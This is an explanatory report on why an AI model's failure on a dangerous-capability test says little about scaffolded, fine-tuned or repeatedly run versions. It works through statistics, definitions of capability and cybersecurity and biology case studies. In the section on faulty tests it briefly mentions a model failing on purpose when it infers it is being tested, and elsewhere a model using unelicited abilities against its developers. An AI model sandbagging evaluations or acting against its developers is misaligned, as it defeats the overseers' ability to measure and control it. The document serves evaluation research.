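# When an AI model's failure on a test shows that modified versions would fail too

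## What is inferred, and from what

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these evaluations, and some cover dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, guiding a novice through work with a pathogen, or doing the research that would produce a stronger AI system. Systems often fail these tasks, and readers take the reported failure as evidence that the model is safe in this respect. But after the test, a user may connect the model to new tools, a company may write better software around it, and anyone who holds a copy may train it further. People who still rely on the failed test are then using one system's result to judge others that nobody has tested.

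### The parts of a tested system

An AI *model* is a program that computes an output from an input. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network act on one another. A developer first trains the model on very general data. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the finished model, usually to suit it to some purpose, and is much cheaper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, whereas some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

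People need other software to use a model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it prompts (the inputs it processes), tools such as a web browser or a command line, a memory, and a loop in which it acts. A model is *frozen* if its weights stay the same while this software changes. *Elicitation* is the deliberate effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning.

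Evaluators therefore test one exact combination of model, software, tools and limits, which this report calls the *tested system*. A *negative finding* is a result in which that system failed at a task, or showed no measurable ability at it, under stated test conditions. Bengio and colleagues likewise define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

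Researchers often leave out the conditions under which they tested a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts it audited draw conclusions about "AI" as a category, not about the models tested. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether the mode was on. The paper describes a made-up but typical case in which researchers test a small model with no tools and no reasoning mode, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. It argues that a capability claim that omits the settings is only a claim about a testing configuration. It did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the broad conclusions are false.

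### Fifty failed attempts

Suppose that evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a server. They set up a copy of the server on a closed network and put a secret random string in a file that the model has no permission to read. An attempt succeeds if the model submits the string. The scaffold gives the model a command line, a short description of the task and at most 200 commands per attempt. The evaluators run 50 independent attempts, each starting with a fresh copy of the server and an empty memory. None succeeds, and they report that the model cannot break into the server.

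That statement has at least three readings. On the *test reading*, it means only that this system did not succeed in these 50 attempts, which requires no inference. On the *frozen-model reading*, the model would not succeed under any prompt or scaffold while its weights stay the same, even with a debugger, a higher limit on commands or a page of advice about common security flaws. On the *budget reading*, the model would not succeed after any modification, including changes to its weights, within a stated *modification budget*, meaning the money, computing time, skill, data and access available to whoever modifies the system.

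The reading a decision requires depends on what access people will have to the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own machines and sells no fine-tuning service, the frozen-model reading is often enough, since customers can change only the prompts and the surrounding software. If the company publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, only the budget reading covers the changes people may then make to the model.

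What "can" means depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, discusses David Lewis's account, on which something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish, given the facts about its larynx and nervous system. A person with a normal larynx can, but not if we also hold fixed that they never learned the language. Garrett takes Lewis to mean logical compatibility and objects that this is too weak, because an ape speaking Finnish with an ordinary ape larynx is not a logical contradiction.

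A very similar objection applies to language models, which assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text. As Li and Liu (2026) note in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a model gives a probability above zero to a great many strings that it will in practice never produce. A correct attack on the server may well be among them. If "can" meant only "with a probability above zero", almost every claim that a model cannot do something would be false, and none would be of interest. Li and Liu instead consider the behaviors a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support.

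### The inference in symbols

Let m0 be the tested system, M(B) the set of systems that someone can make from it with modification budget B, and p(m) the chance that system m succeeds in an attempt at the task. The 50 attempts are evidence about p(m0). The conclusion that people want is about a different quantity:

max p(m), taken over all m in M(B)

The tested model's success rate is used to infer the highest success rate among its modified versions. The hope is that this highest rate is below some tolerable level. An *inability argument* holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that such arguments typically rest on capability evaluations. They therefore depend on this inference.

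Nobody is obliged to spend the budget, so m0 is itself a member of M(B). It follows that

p(m0) ≤ max p(m)

and this inequality works in one direction only. If p(m0) is high, the maximum is at least as high. If p(m0) is low, the maximum may be low or may be close to one. To conclude that it is low, one needs a further premise about how much B can add to the success rate, and repeated failures of m0 do not supply that premise however many there are. (They do not even fix p(m0) at zero, since a system with a small chance of success will also fail many times in a row.)

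The set M(B) grows with B, so the maximum cannot fall. A negative conclusion that holds for a government laboratory therefore also holds for an amateur whose resources are a subset of the laboratory's, but the reverse does not follow. With no limit on B, the negative conclusion is nearly always false, because a developer with enough resources could start from the old weights and train what amounts to a new model.

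How large B should be is disputed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties B to the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and says evaluators should look for the performance that is likely achievable with about that much effort. It also acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a model's score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. To be safe, evaluators could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open.

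B also has to limit what the modifier knows. Someone who already has the secret string can put it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, or fine-tune the model to produce it. The frozen-model reading would then be false for almost every task with a written answer, if "any prompt" is taken literally. But such a person doesn't need the model, so the case doesn't matter for risk.

Evaluators also need to state what success rate is tolerable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them under a limit on computation. If the probability is below a tiny bound, success is practically impossible, and if it is above a much higher bound, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two bounds, results vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. A company that wants to sell an automated security tester needs reliable success, but variable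 results may be good enough for an attacker who has to get in only once.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If one of the 50 attempts had produced the secret string, that would have been enough to show that some system in M(B) can do the task. The claim that no system in M(B) can do it covers every member of the set, including systems that use software nobody has written yet, and a test of m0 examines only one member. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success conclusively sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. More training, a different scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn the failure into a success, and they note that no principled method exists for telling when elicitation has reached its best.

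A single success proves less than this may suggest. It shows that p(m0) is above zero, which is some way from showing that the system is reliable, and on a multiple-choice test it may be a lucky guess. (With a long random string, luck is hardly a worry.)

Despite their claim about upper bounds, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk that people misuse an existing system, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. In the notation above, the evaluators would set B to the attackers' finite budget and search M(B) harder than the attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart think this condition is extremely hard to meet and say that current evaluations do not meet it. Still, evaluators can gather evidence for a claim about every modification in a bounded set, which they cannot do for a claim about all possible modifications.

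### What it is for a model to have a capability

So far, "success" has meant an observable event, but people who say that a model lacks an ability usually mean something about the model that underlies such events. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often judge whether a model has a capability by whether it can do tasks that supposedly require it. Cognitive scientists are wary of this inference. They distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular constraints. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that cannot answer such a test in the required format may still show the competence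 in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that respects the distinction. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". More fully, there must be some set of background conditions under which, over a range of test questions, the model's output is reliably a success if the best explanation of that output is that the model was directed at the task. They identify the model with its architecture and weights, and count prompts, sampling methods and most scaffolding as background conditions.

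Saying that a model "tried" to do something does not imply that it has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for whether a model tried. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to always output 57 gives the same correct answer, but it fails the test, and its answer is no evidence that it can add.

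Under this definition, the evaluators must read what happened in the 50 attempts on the server. In some of them, the model may have declined to attack anything, or misread the task and listed the files it was allowed to see. Those attempts do not count against the ability, because the model was not trying to break in. Attempts in which it looked for a flaw and missed it do count, but only for one prompt and one scaffold. A model has the capability if some set of conditions would bring reliable success, so it lacks the capability only if no set would. Saying that a model lacks the ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense is therefore very close to asserting the frozen-model reading. Success with the prompt that contains the secret string does not show the ability, because copying text is not an attempt to break in.

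The definition runs into trouble if training is so effective that no prompt could get a model to try a harmful task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. Under the amended definition, the model lacks the ability, which seems right for a frozen model behind a company's website. But this gives no assurance about what the model will do once someone fine-tunes it.

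### Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning

Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on written accounts of similar break-ins, and the fine-tuned model finds the string in most of its attempts. Did the original model have the ability?

Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new one, and credit the success to it, because they think fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model with the old weights as its starting point. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they count this as indirect evidence that the old model had the ability too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes another conception, under which a model can add if any circuit within it can perform addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. By that standard, the original model may have been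 able to break into the server even though nothing in its behavior showed it.

Li and Liu make the answer depend on accessible support, the behavior already within practical reach. Training that makes such behavior more likely is elicitation, and training that brings new behavior within reach is creation. But they also hold that what is within reach depends on the base model, the sampling method, the signal used to evaluate outputs and the computing budget. An attack that turns up once in 100,000 samples is accessible to someone who can draw and check 100,000 samples, but not to someone who can draw only 50. The same fine-tuning run could then count as elicitation for the first person and creation for the second.

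Test scores from before the fine-tuning do not establish whether a capability was latent or absent, because both cases can produce identical results, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They want to distinguish the two largely because of the resources each requires. A latent capability may take little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. A capability that must be taught requires more information, and the barrier to acquiring it is more predictable.

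The risk from people who modify models depends on this cost. Whether M(B) contains a system that breaks into the server doesn't depend on whether we say fine-tuning uncovered the ability or installed it. For this risk, the distinction is useful only for estimating the cost of a modification nobody has tried yet. But Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use capabilities that human evaluators failed to bring out. In that case, an ability already in the weights could matter without anyone modifying the model.

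The choice of words matters to readers of the evaluators' report. "The model lacks the ability to break into the server" may be true on Harding and Sharadin's definition even if a week of cheap fine-tuning would produce a system that does it. A company about to publish the weights could easily take that sentence as reassurance. The evaluators would do better to write that the model, with a command line and at most 200 commands per attempt, failed in all 50 attempts, and that they tried no other scaffold and no fine-tuning.

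## What a failed test shows about the system tested

Evaluators usually want to know p(m0), the chance that the same system would succeed on its next attempt. If the test works, the 50 failures on the server put an upper limit on that chance.

### The limit from zero successes

If the system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all 50 with probability (1 − p)^50. For p = 1%, this comes to about 61%, so a system that breaks in once per hundred attempts will more often than not fail all 50. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes. It has a probability of 5% when

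(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The evaluators can therefore report with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 5.8%. This means that if the true rate were higher, 50 straight failures would occur less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 5.8% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was plausible before the test. After n straight failures, the limit is about 3/n unless n is small.

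| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still open at 95% confidence | Chance that a system with a 1% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

A system that succeeds 5.8% of the time has a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, which is enough for an attacker who can tell which run succeeded.

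The limit also applies only to the task the evaluators used. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a success probability for a given agent on a given task, and the overall rate as the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up. Fifty attempts on one server set a limit for that server. If the evaluators had tried 50 randomly chosen servers once each, the 5.8% limit would apply to the average over all such servers, and the system might still break into a few of them every time.

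### Testing against a threshold

A limit of 5.8% is good enough for some purposes and useless for others, so evaluators need to say in advance what rate would worry them. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this into a one-sided statistical test. Evaluators choose a safety threshold p0 and start from the hypothesis that the true rate is at or above it. They may conclude that the rate is lower only if their results would be very improbable under that hypothesis. This puts the burden of proof on evaluators who claim the model lacks the capability, and those who run too few trials have to report that they could not rule it out.

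To conclude with 95% confidence that a system's success rate is below 5%, evaluators need 59 attempts without a success. For a threshold of 1%, they need 299, so no result from 50 attempts would be enough. For a threshold of 10%, they can conclude that the rate is below it even after one success in 50 attempts.

Each attempt at a long task takes substantial resources, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test. After each attempt, the evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be under a worrying success rate and under a tolerable one, and they stop once the ratio passes a preset limit. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Testing many capabilities at once requires more attempts for each one, because every test adds another chance of a false all-clear. The simplest correction divides the permitted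 error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, it raises the requirement from 299 attempts without a success to 528 for each capability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluators had not run enough trials to show it.

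### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Evaluators can also weigh a clean result by how much more probable it is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. Kaur (2026) does this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which evaluators send a model harmful requests and count the harmful outputs. The same mathematics applies to successful break-ins.

Suppose that a model produces harmful output either for 0.1% of prompts, which would be too many, or for 0.05%, which would be acceptable. The evaluators send 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, and see no harmful output. A model with the higher rate would give this clean result 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second:

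[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Someone who began by giving each of the two rates a 50% probability should now give the higher one about 44%.

The ratio is roughly e^(−nd), where n is the number of prompts and d is the difference between the two rates, so it is even closer to 1 for rarer events. If both rates are ten times lower, both kinds of model will nearly always pass, and the ratio rises to about 0.97.

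Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean prompts shift the odds toward the safer hypothesis by a factor of almost 14. The shift required depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, should require a shift by a factor of 100. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, this takes 915 prompts. If the worrying rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half that, it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

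Evaluators can get much more out of each trial if they use a procedure that separates capable from incapable systems. Let q1 be the chance that one trial produces a success from a capable system, and q0 the chance that it records a success from an incapable one. Each failed trial then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, the ratio is 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. Evaluators would need roughly 4,400 of the prompts in the first example to match that single trial. A high q1 alone does not make a failed trial strong evidence. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed trials provide only 2.92 bits, because the procedure usually succeeds on either kind of system. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them.

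On the server, a system can hardly submit the secret string without breaking in, so q0 is practically zero and the strength of the evidence from the 50 failures depends on q1. If capable systems succeed in 90% of attempts under these conditions, one failure cuts the odds that the system has the ability tenfold. If they succeed in only 2%, because 200 commands are rarely enough, all 50 failures together multiply those odds by about 0.36. To estimate q1, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know has the ability, run through the same test. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability in them.

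Testers can also easily count too many trials. A tester who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run only one trial. Prompts written from a shared template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number of trials is about 29% of the number of prompts.

### When the test itself is at fault

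All of these calculations assume that the test works. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a similar assumption in estimates of catastrophic risk, with the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in that argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Similarly, about 30,000 failed attempts to break into the server would lower the upper limit to 0.01%, but if there is a 1% chance that a mistake in the setup made the break-in impossible, most of those attempts would add little evidence.

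A capable system may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It may refuse the task because of its safety training. It may find the secret string but submit it in a form that the scoring program rejects. The task may be broken, for example because a service the attack depends on never started. The limit of 200 commands may end attempts that were going well. A model may also fail on purpose if it infers that it is being tested. In that case, a positive control that does not behave this way overstates what the test can detect.

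More attempts under the same conditions will usually reproduce these failures. Evaluators can find many of them by reading the records of the attempts and by checking that a known solution passes within the same limits. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends in its elicitation guidelines that evaluators first make a basic effort to get good performance, then treat the remaining failures differently depending on whether more elicitation would probably fix them easily.

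### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

Some evaluations test whether a model helps people do something by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. A negative finding in such an evaluation is a failure to detect a difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stood in for a more worrying procedure. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

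The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (ratio of rates 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759).

That p-value means that the results would be unsurprising if the models made no difference, but also if they raised the completion rate by half. The effects in the interval, which are those reasonably compatible with the data, range from cutting the rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A claim that there was no important effect would require an interval that contains only unimportant effects. This trial doesn't rule out a doubling, though it is good evidence against a fivefold increase, at least for novices like these with the same models and training.

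The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. On one of the five tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this pooling after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered outcome. Then they divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, which showed progress that the count of completed sequences had missed.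 The language-model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps, and for each task the estimated probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

### How far from success

A count of zero likewise does not show how close an AI system came to succeeding when it worked alone. Imagine two systems that both fail all 50 attempts on the server. One never gets further than listing the files it may read. The other finds the security flaw in 40 attempts and writes a working attack in 15, but always reaches the command limit before it can read the secret string. The upper limit on the success rate is 5.8% for both, yet the second system might succeed if it were just allowed more commands.

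In METR's (2025) study of real software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests in 38% of cases. When reviewers examined a subset of its work by hand, they judged none of it ready to merge as it stood. METR argued that automatic scoring overestimates what a model can do, but the same results show that a model can score zero on readiness to merge and still write a good deal of working code.

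Evaluators can record partial progress by giving credit for *milestones*, intermediate steps on the way to success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues also started the system from a prepared state at each milestone, so that it could attempt late steps even if it never reached them unaided. If every milestone is necessary, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the rates for the steps, so a few failures at each step can support a very low estimate. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700.

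*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes this record and shows that its value depends on what happens after a failure. The paper estimates how many tries at individual steps a system could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The estimate is 185 tries if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, but 10 if the system keeps its progress. An attacker who has found a working password would normally keep it, so the lower figure may often be more realistic.

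Both figures assume that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, and the test does not check this. The milestones also have to be unavoidable. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that milestone estimates were lower than actual success rates for many real-world tasks, and attributed this to the method's restrictive assumptions. Partial credit is therefore safer as a warning that a system is close to succeeding than as proof that it is far from it. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise holds that confidence in an inability argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold for concern.

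A set of tests can also have gaps between levels of difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model in which tests lie along a single scale of danger, and the highest level that any test detects serves as a lower bound on the system's true level. Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, y* the threshold for concern, and y the system's true level. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is then

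exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With evenly sensitive tests, even the weaker of two test suites has just under a 10% chance of missing a system that reaches the top of the scale. If few tests exist above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, it exceeds 80%. These numbers are illustrative, and real dangers do not fall on one scale. Still, the model shows how a suite can give good warning for years and then miss the systems that matter most.

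### What more attempts leave open

Suppose the evaluators check their setup, find nothing wrong, and continue until the system has failed 5,000 times. The upper limit on p(m0) falls from 5.8% to 0.06%, but even 5,000 failures may be very weak evidence that modified versions would fail too.

Kaur compares a model that could produce a harmful output under some elicitation procedure with one that could not produce it under any procedure. If the output is rare under the procedure actually used, both models will almost always give a clean result, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. The failures would be informative if systems that could be modified to succeed usually showed some success before modification. Hong and colleagues do not assume this about their own trial, and they warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with additional scaffolding and tools. More attempts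 with m0 narrow the range of p(m0), but alone they give no information about the other systems in M(B).

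## What tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts add to a frozen model

Someone who cannot change a model's weights can still run it more times, let each attempt last longer, and give it better tools and instructions. Running the same system again is the simplest of these changes. In some studies such changes raised scores from near zero to perfect, and in others they made little difference.

### Repeated attempts

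The 50 failures on the server leave open a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, at which 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success. In general, k independent attempts at success rate p succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

To profit from this, an attacker needs a *verifier*, a procedure that reliably tells whether an attempt succeeded.

Suppose the evaluators want to show that 100 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time. The rate per attempt then has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. To establish this with 95% confidence, they need about 5,840 attempts without a success. In general, they need

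n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4k

clean attempts, which is about 58 for every attempt they expect from the attacker.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others went. This is reasonable for fresh attempts on one server by a model with an empty memory. It is wrong if 5.8% is an average over many servers. If the system breaks into 5.8% of them every time and never into the rest, 100 attempts on each server leave the success rate at 5.8%. Smaller differences between servers also reduce the gain, because the average of (1 − p)^k over all servers is never lower than (1 − p)^k at the average p.

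The assumption also fails if one attempt affects the next. A real server may lock an account after several wrong passwords, which makes later attempts harder. But an attacker may also study each failure and improve the instructions, in which case the formula understates the chance of success.

### The same security tests with better tools

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, April 2024) tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. The researchers generated most of the programs at random, so that models could not have memorized the answers, and made sure that every program had a solution. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, in which an input that is too long overwrites neighboring memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states",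 though they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

Within months, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. The original prompt contained the program's source code and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, gave it up to 16 steps per attempt, and supplied a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attempt had worked. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a second set covering other kinds of memory corruption.

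These headline figures combine several changes. Glazunov and Brand also reported separate results, and those for GPT-4 Turbo are below. Scores for 20 attempts count the best attempt on each task.

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
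| Original prompt with better crash detection, 1 attempt | not applicable | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt with better crash detection, 20 attempts | not applicable | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, tools and room to reason produced most of the gain, raising the score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. Repeating the original prompt 20 times produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from further repeats to level off at about 0.50. An evaluator who ran the original test many more times would have found no full solution, even though the same model could solve every task with better software.

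On the memory corruption tests, much of the gain came from a change in scoring. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a program that makes memory errors easier to detect, because the original setup did not reproduce crashes consistently. This alone doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same prompt and a single attempt. Naptime's tools then raised it only to 0.36, and repeated attempts produced the rest of the gain. Some tasks also had an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. Without that solution, Naptime's best score for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The headline comparison with 0.24 is also a little misleading, since GPT-4 Turbo's own score in the original paper was 0.16.

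In the same results, repeated attempts helped far less than the simple formula predicts. If GPT-4 Turbo had had a 32% chance on every memory corruption task with the original prompt, ten attempts would have solved 98% of them. They solved 40%, so the model must have had almost no chance on some tasks under those conditions, however often it tried. Repetition helped much more when Naptime gave the model suitable tools, with ten attempts raising the score from 36% to 69%.

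Weaker models gained less from the new software, Naptime. After 20 attempts on the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime and 0.19 with the original prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but this rose to 0.72 when the prompt included an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability. A low score, even with a good scaffold, may therefore be due to unclear instructions.

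The Naptime rerun showed that a score near zero had not measured the limit of what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tasks. It did not refute everything Bhatt and colleagues had concluded. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, while security researchers have to find the right place to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect researchers' daily work.

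Models have since become much better. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, of up to 12 hours, in its suite of narrow security tests. That progress comes partly from new training, so it doesn't show how much the 2024 models could have improved with better software alone.

### A model that already had the basic tools

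The main evidence to weigh against Naptime is a 2024 study by METR. METR chose 195 tasks to be moderately easy for the agents of the time, including programming jobs, repairs to faulty servers and difficult science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per task.

The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks (± 2 points) in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. The June 2023 version, which had that training, completed 30% (± 6 points) in a similar scaffold. METR then tried to raise this score without changing the model, by adding tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38% (± 6 points), but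 the increase was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The results probably differ from Naptime's because METR's simplest agent could already run commands, see the results and correct its mistakes, while GPT-4 Turbo in the original Meta tests could do none of this. However, using an existing scaffold does not guarantee a fair test. METR tried versions of two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

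The study is not strong evidence that scaffolding can add only a little. An eight-point difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. METR also left out many obvious techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. Most of the tasks were harmless and of a kind OpenAI may already have trained for, so dangerous tasks might leave more room for easy gains. But the task selection could also have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR included some task families only after seeing an agent succeed at some of their tasks, which tends to exclude tasks that every agent would fail.

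### Five improvements for under $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could achieve with a small modification budget and no help from experts or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with public weights, and puzzles from a security competition for high school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string. They developed their improvements on 54 puzzles and kept 36 for testing.

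One study compared five methods, with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Three of the methods change neither the weights nor the scaffold.

| Method | What changes | Computing time, or what eight hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The number of fresh attempts | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each |
| Longer attempts | The rounds of interaction in one attempt | 2.5 hours for 40 rounds, with no gain beyond that |
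| Prompt refinement | The instructions, which the model revises after each failure | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The weights, through fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 7.1 hours |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold, which the model rewrites | About 2.1 hours for each revision, and 1.3 for the final test |

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. Within the eight hours, and for less than $36, Wei and colleagues raised that to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Prompt refinement was the most effective method. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote itself advice about what to stop doing and what to try next. This solved more puzzles than the same number of independent attempts, so even a test that measures success over many independent attempts can understate what the model would achieve if each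 attempt used advice from earlier failures.

The baseline is the success rate of one attempt, while the higher percentage counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts solved it. An attacker can get that benefit only if the target allows several attempts. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish targets that the attacker can reset from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. Someone who has a copy of a program can attack it repeatedly from the same starting state, but a live login page may lock the account or block the attacker after a few failures.

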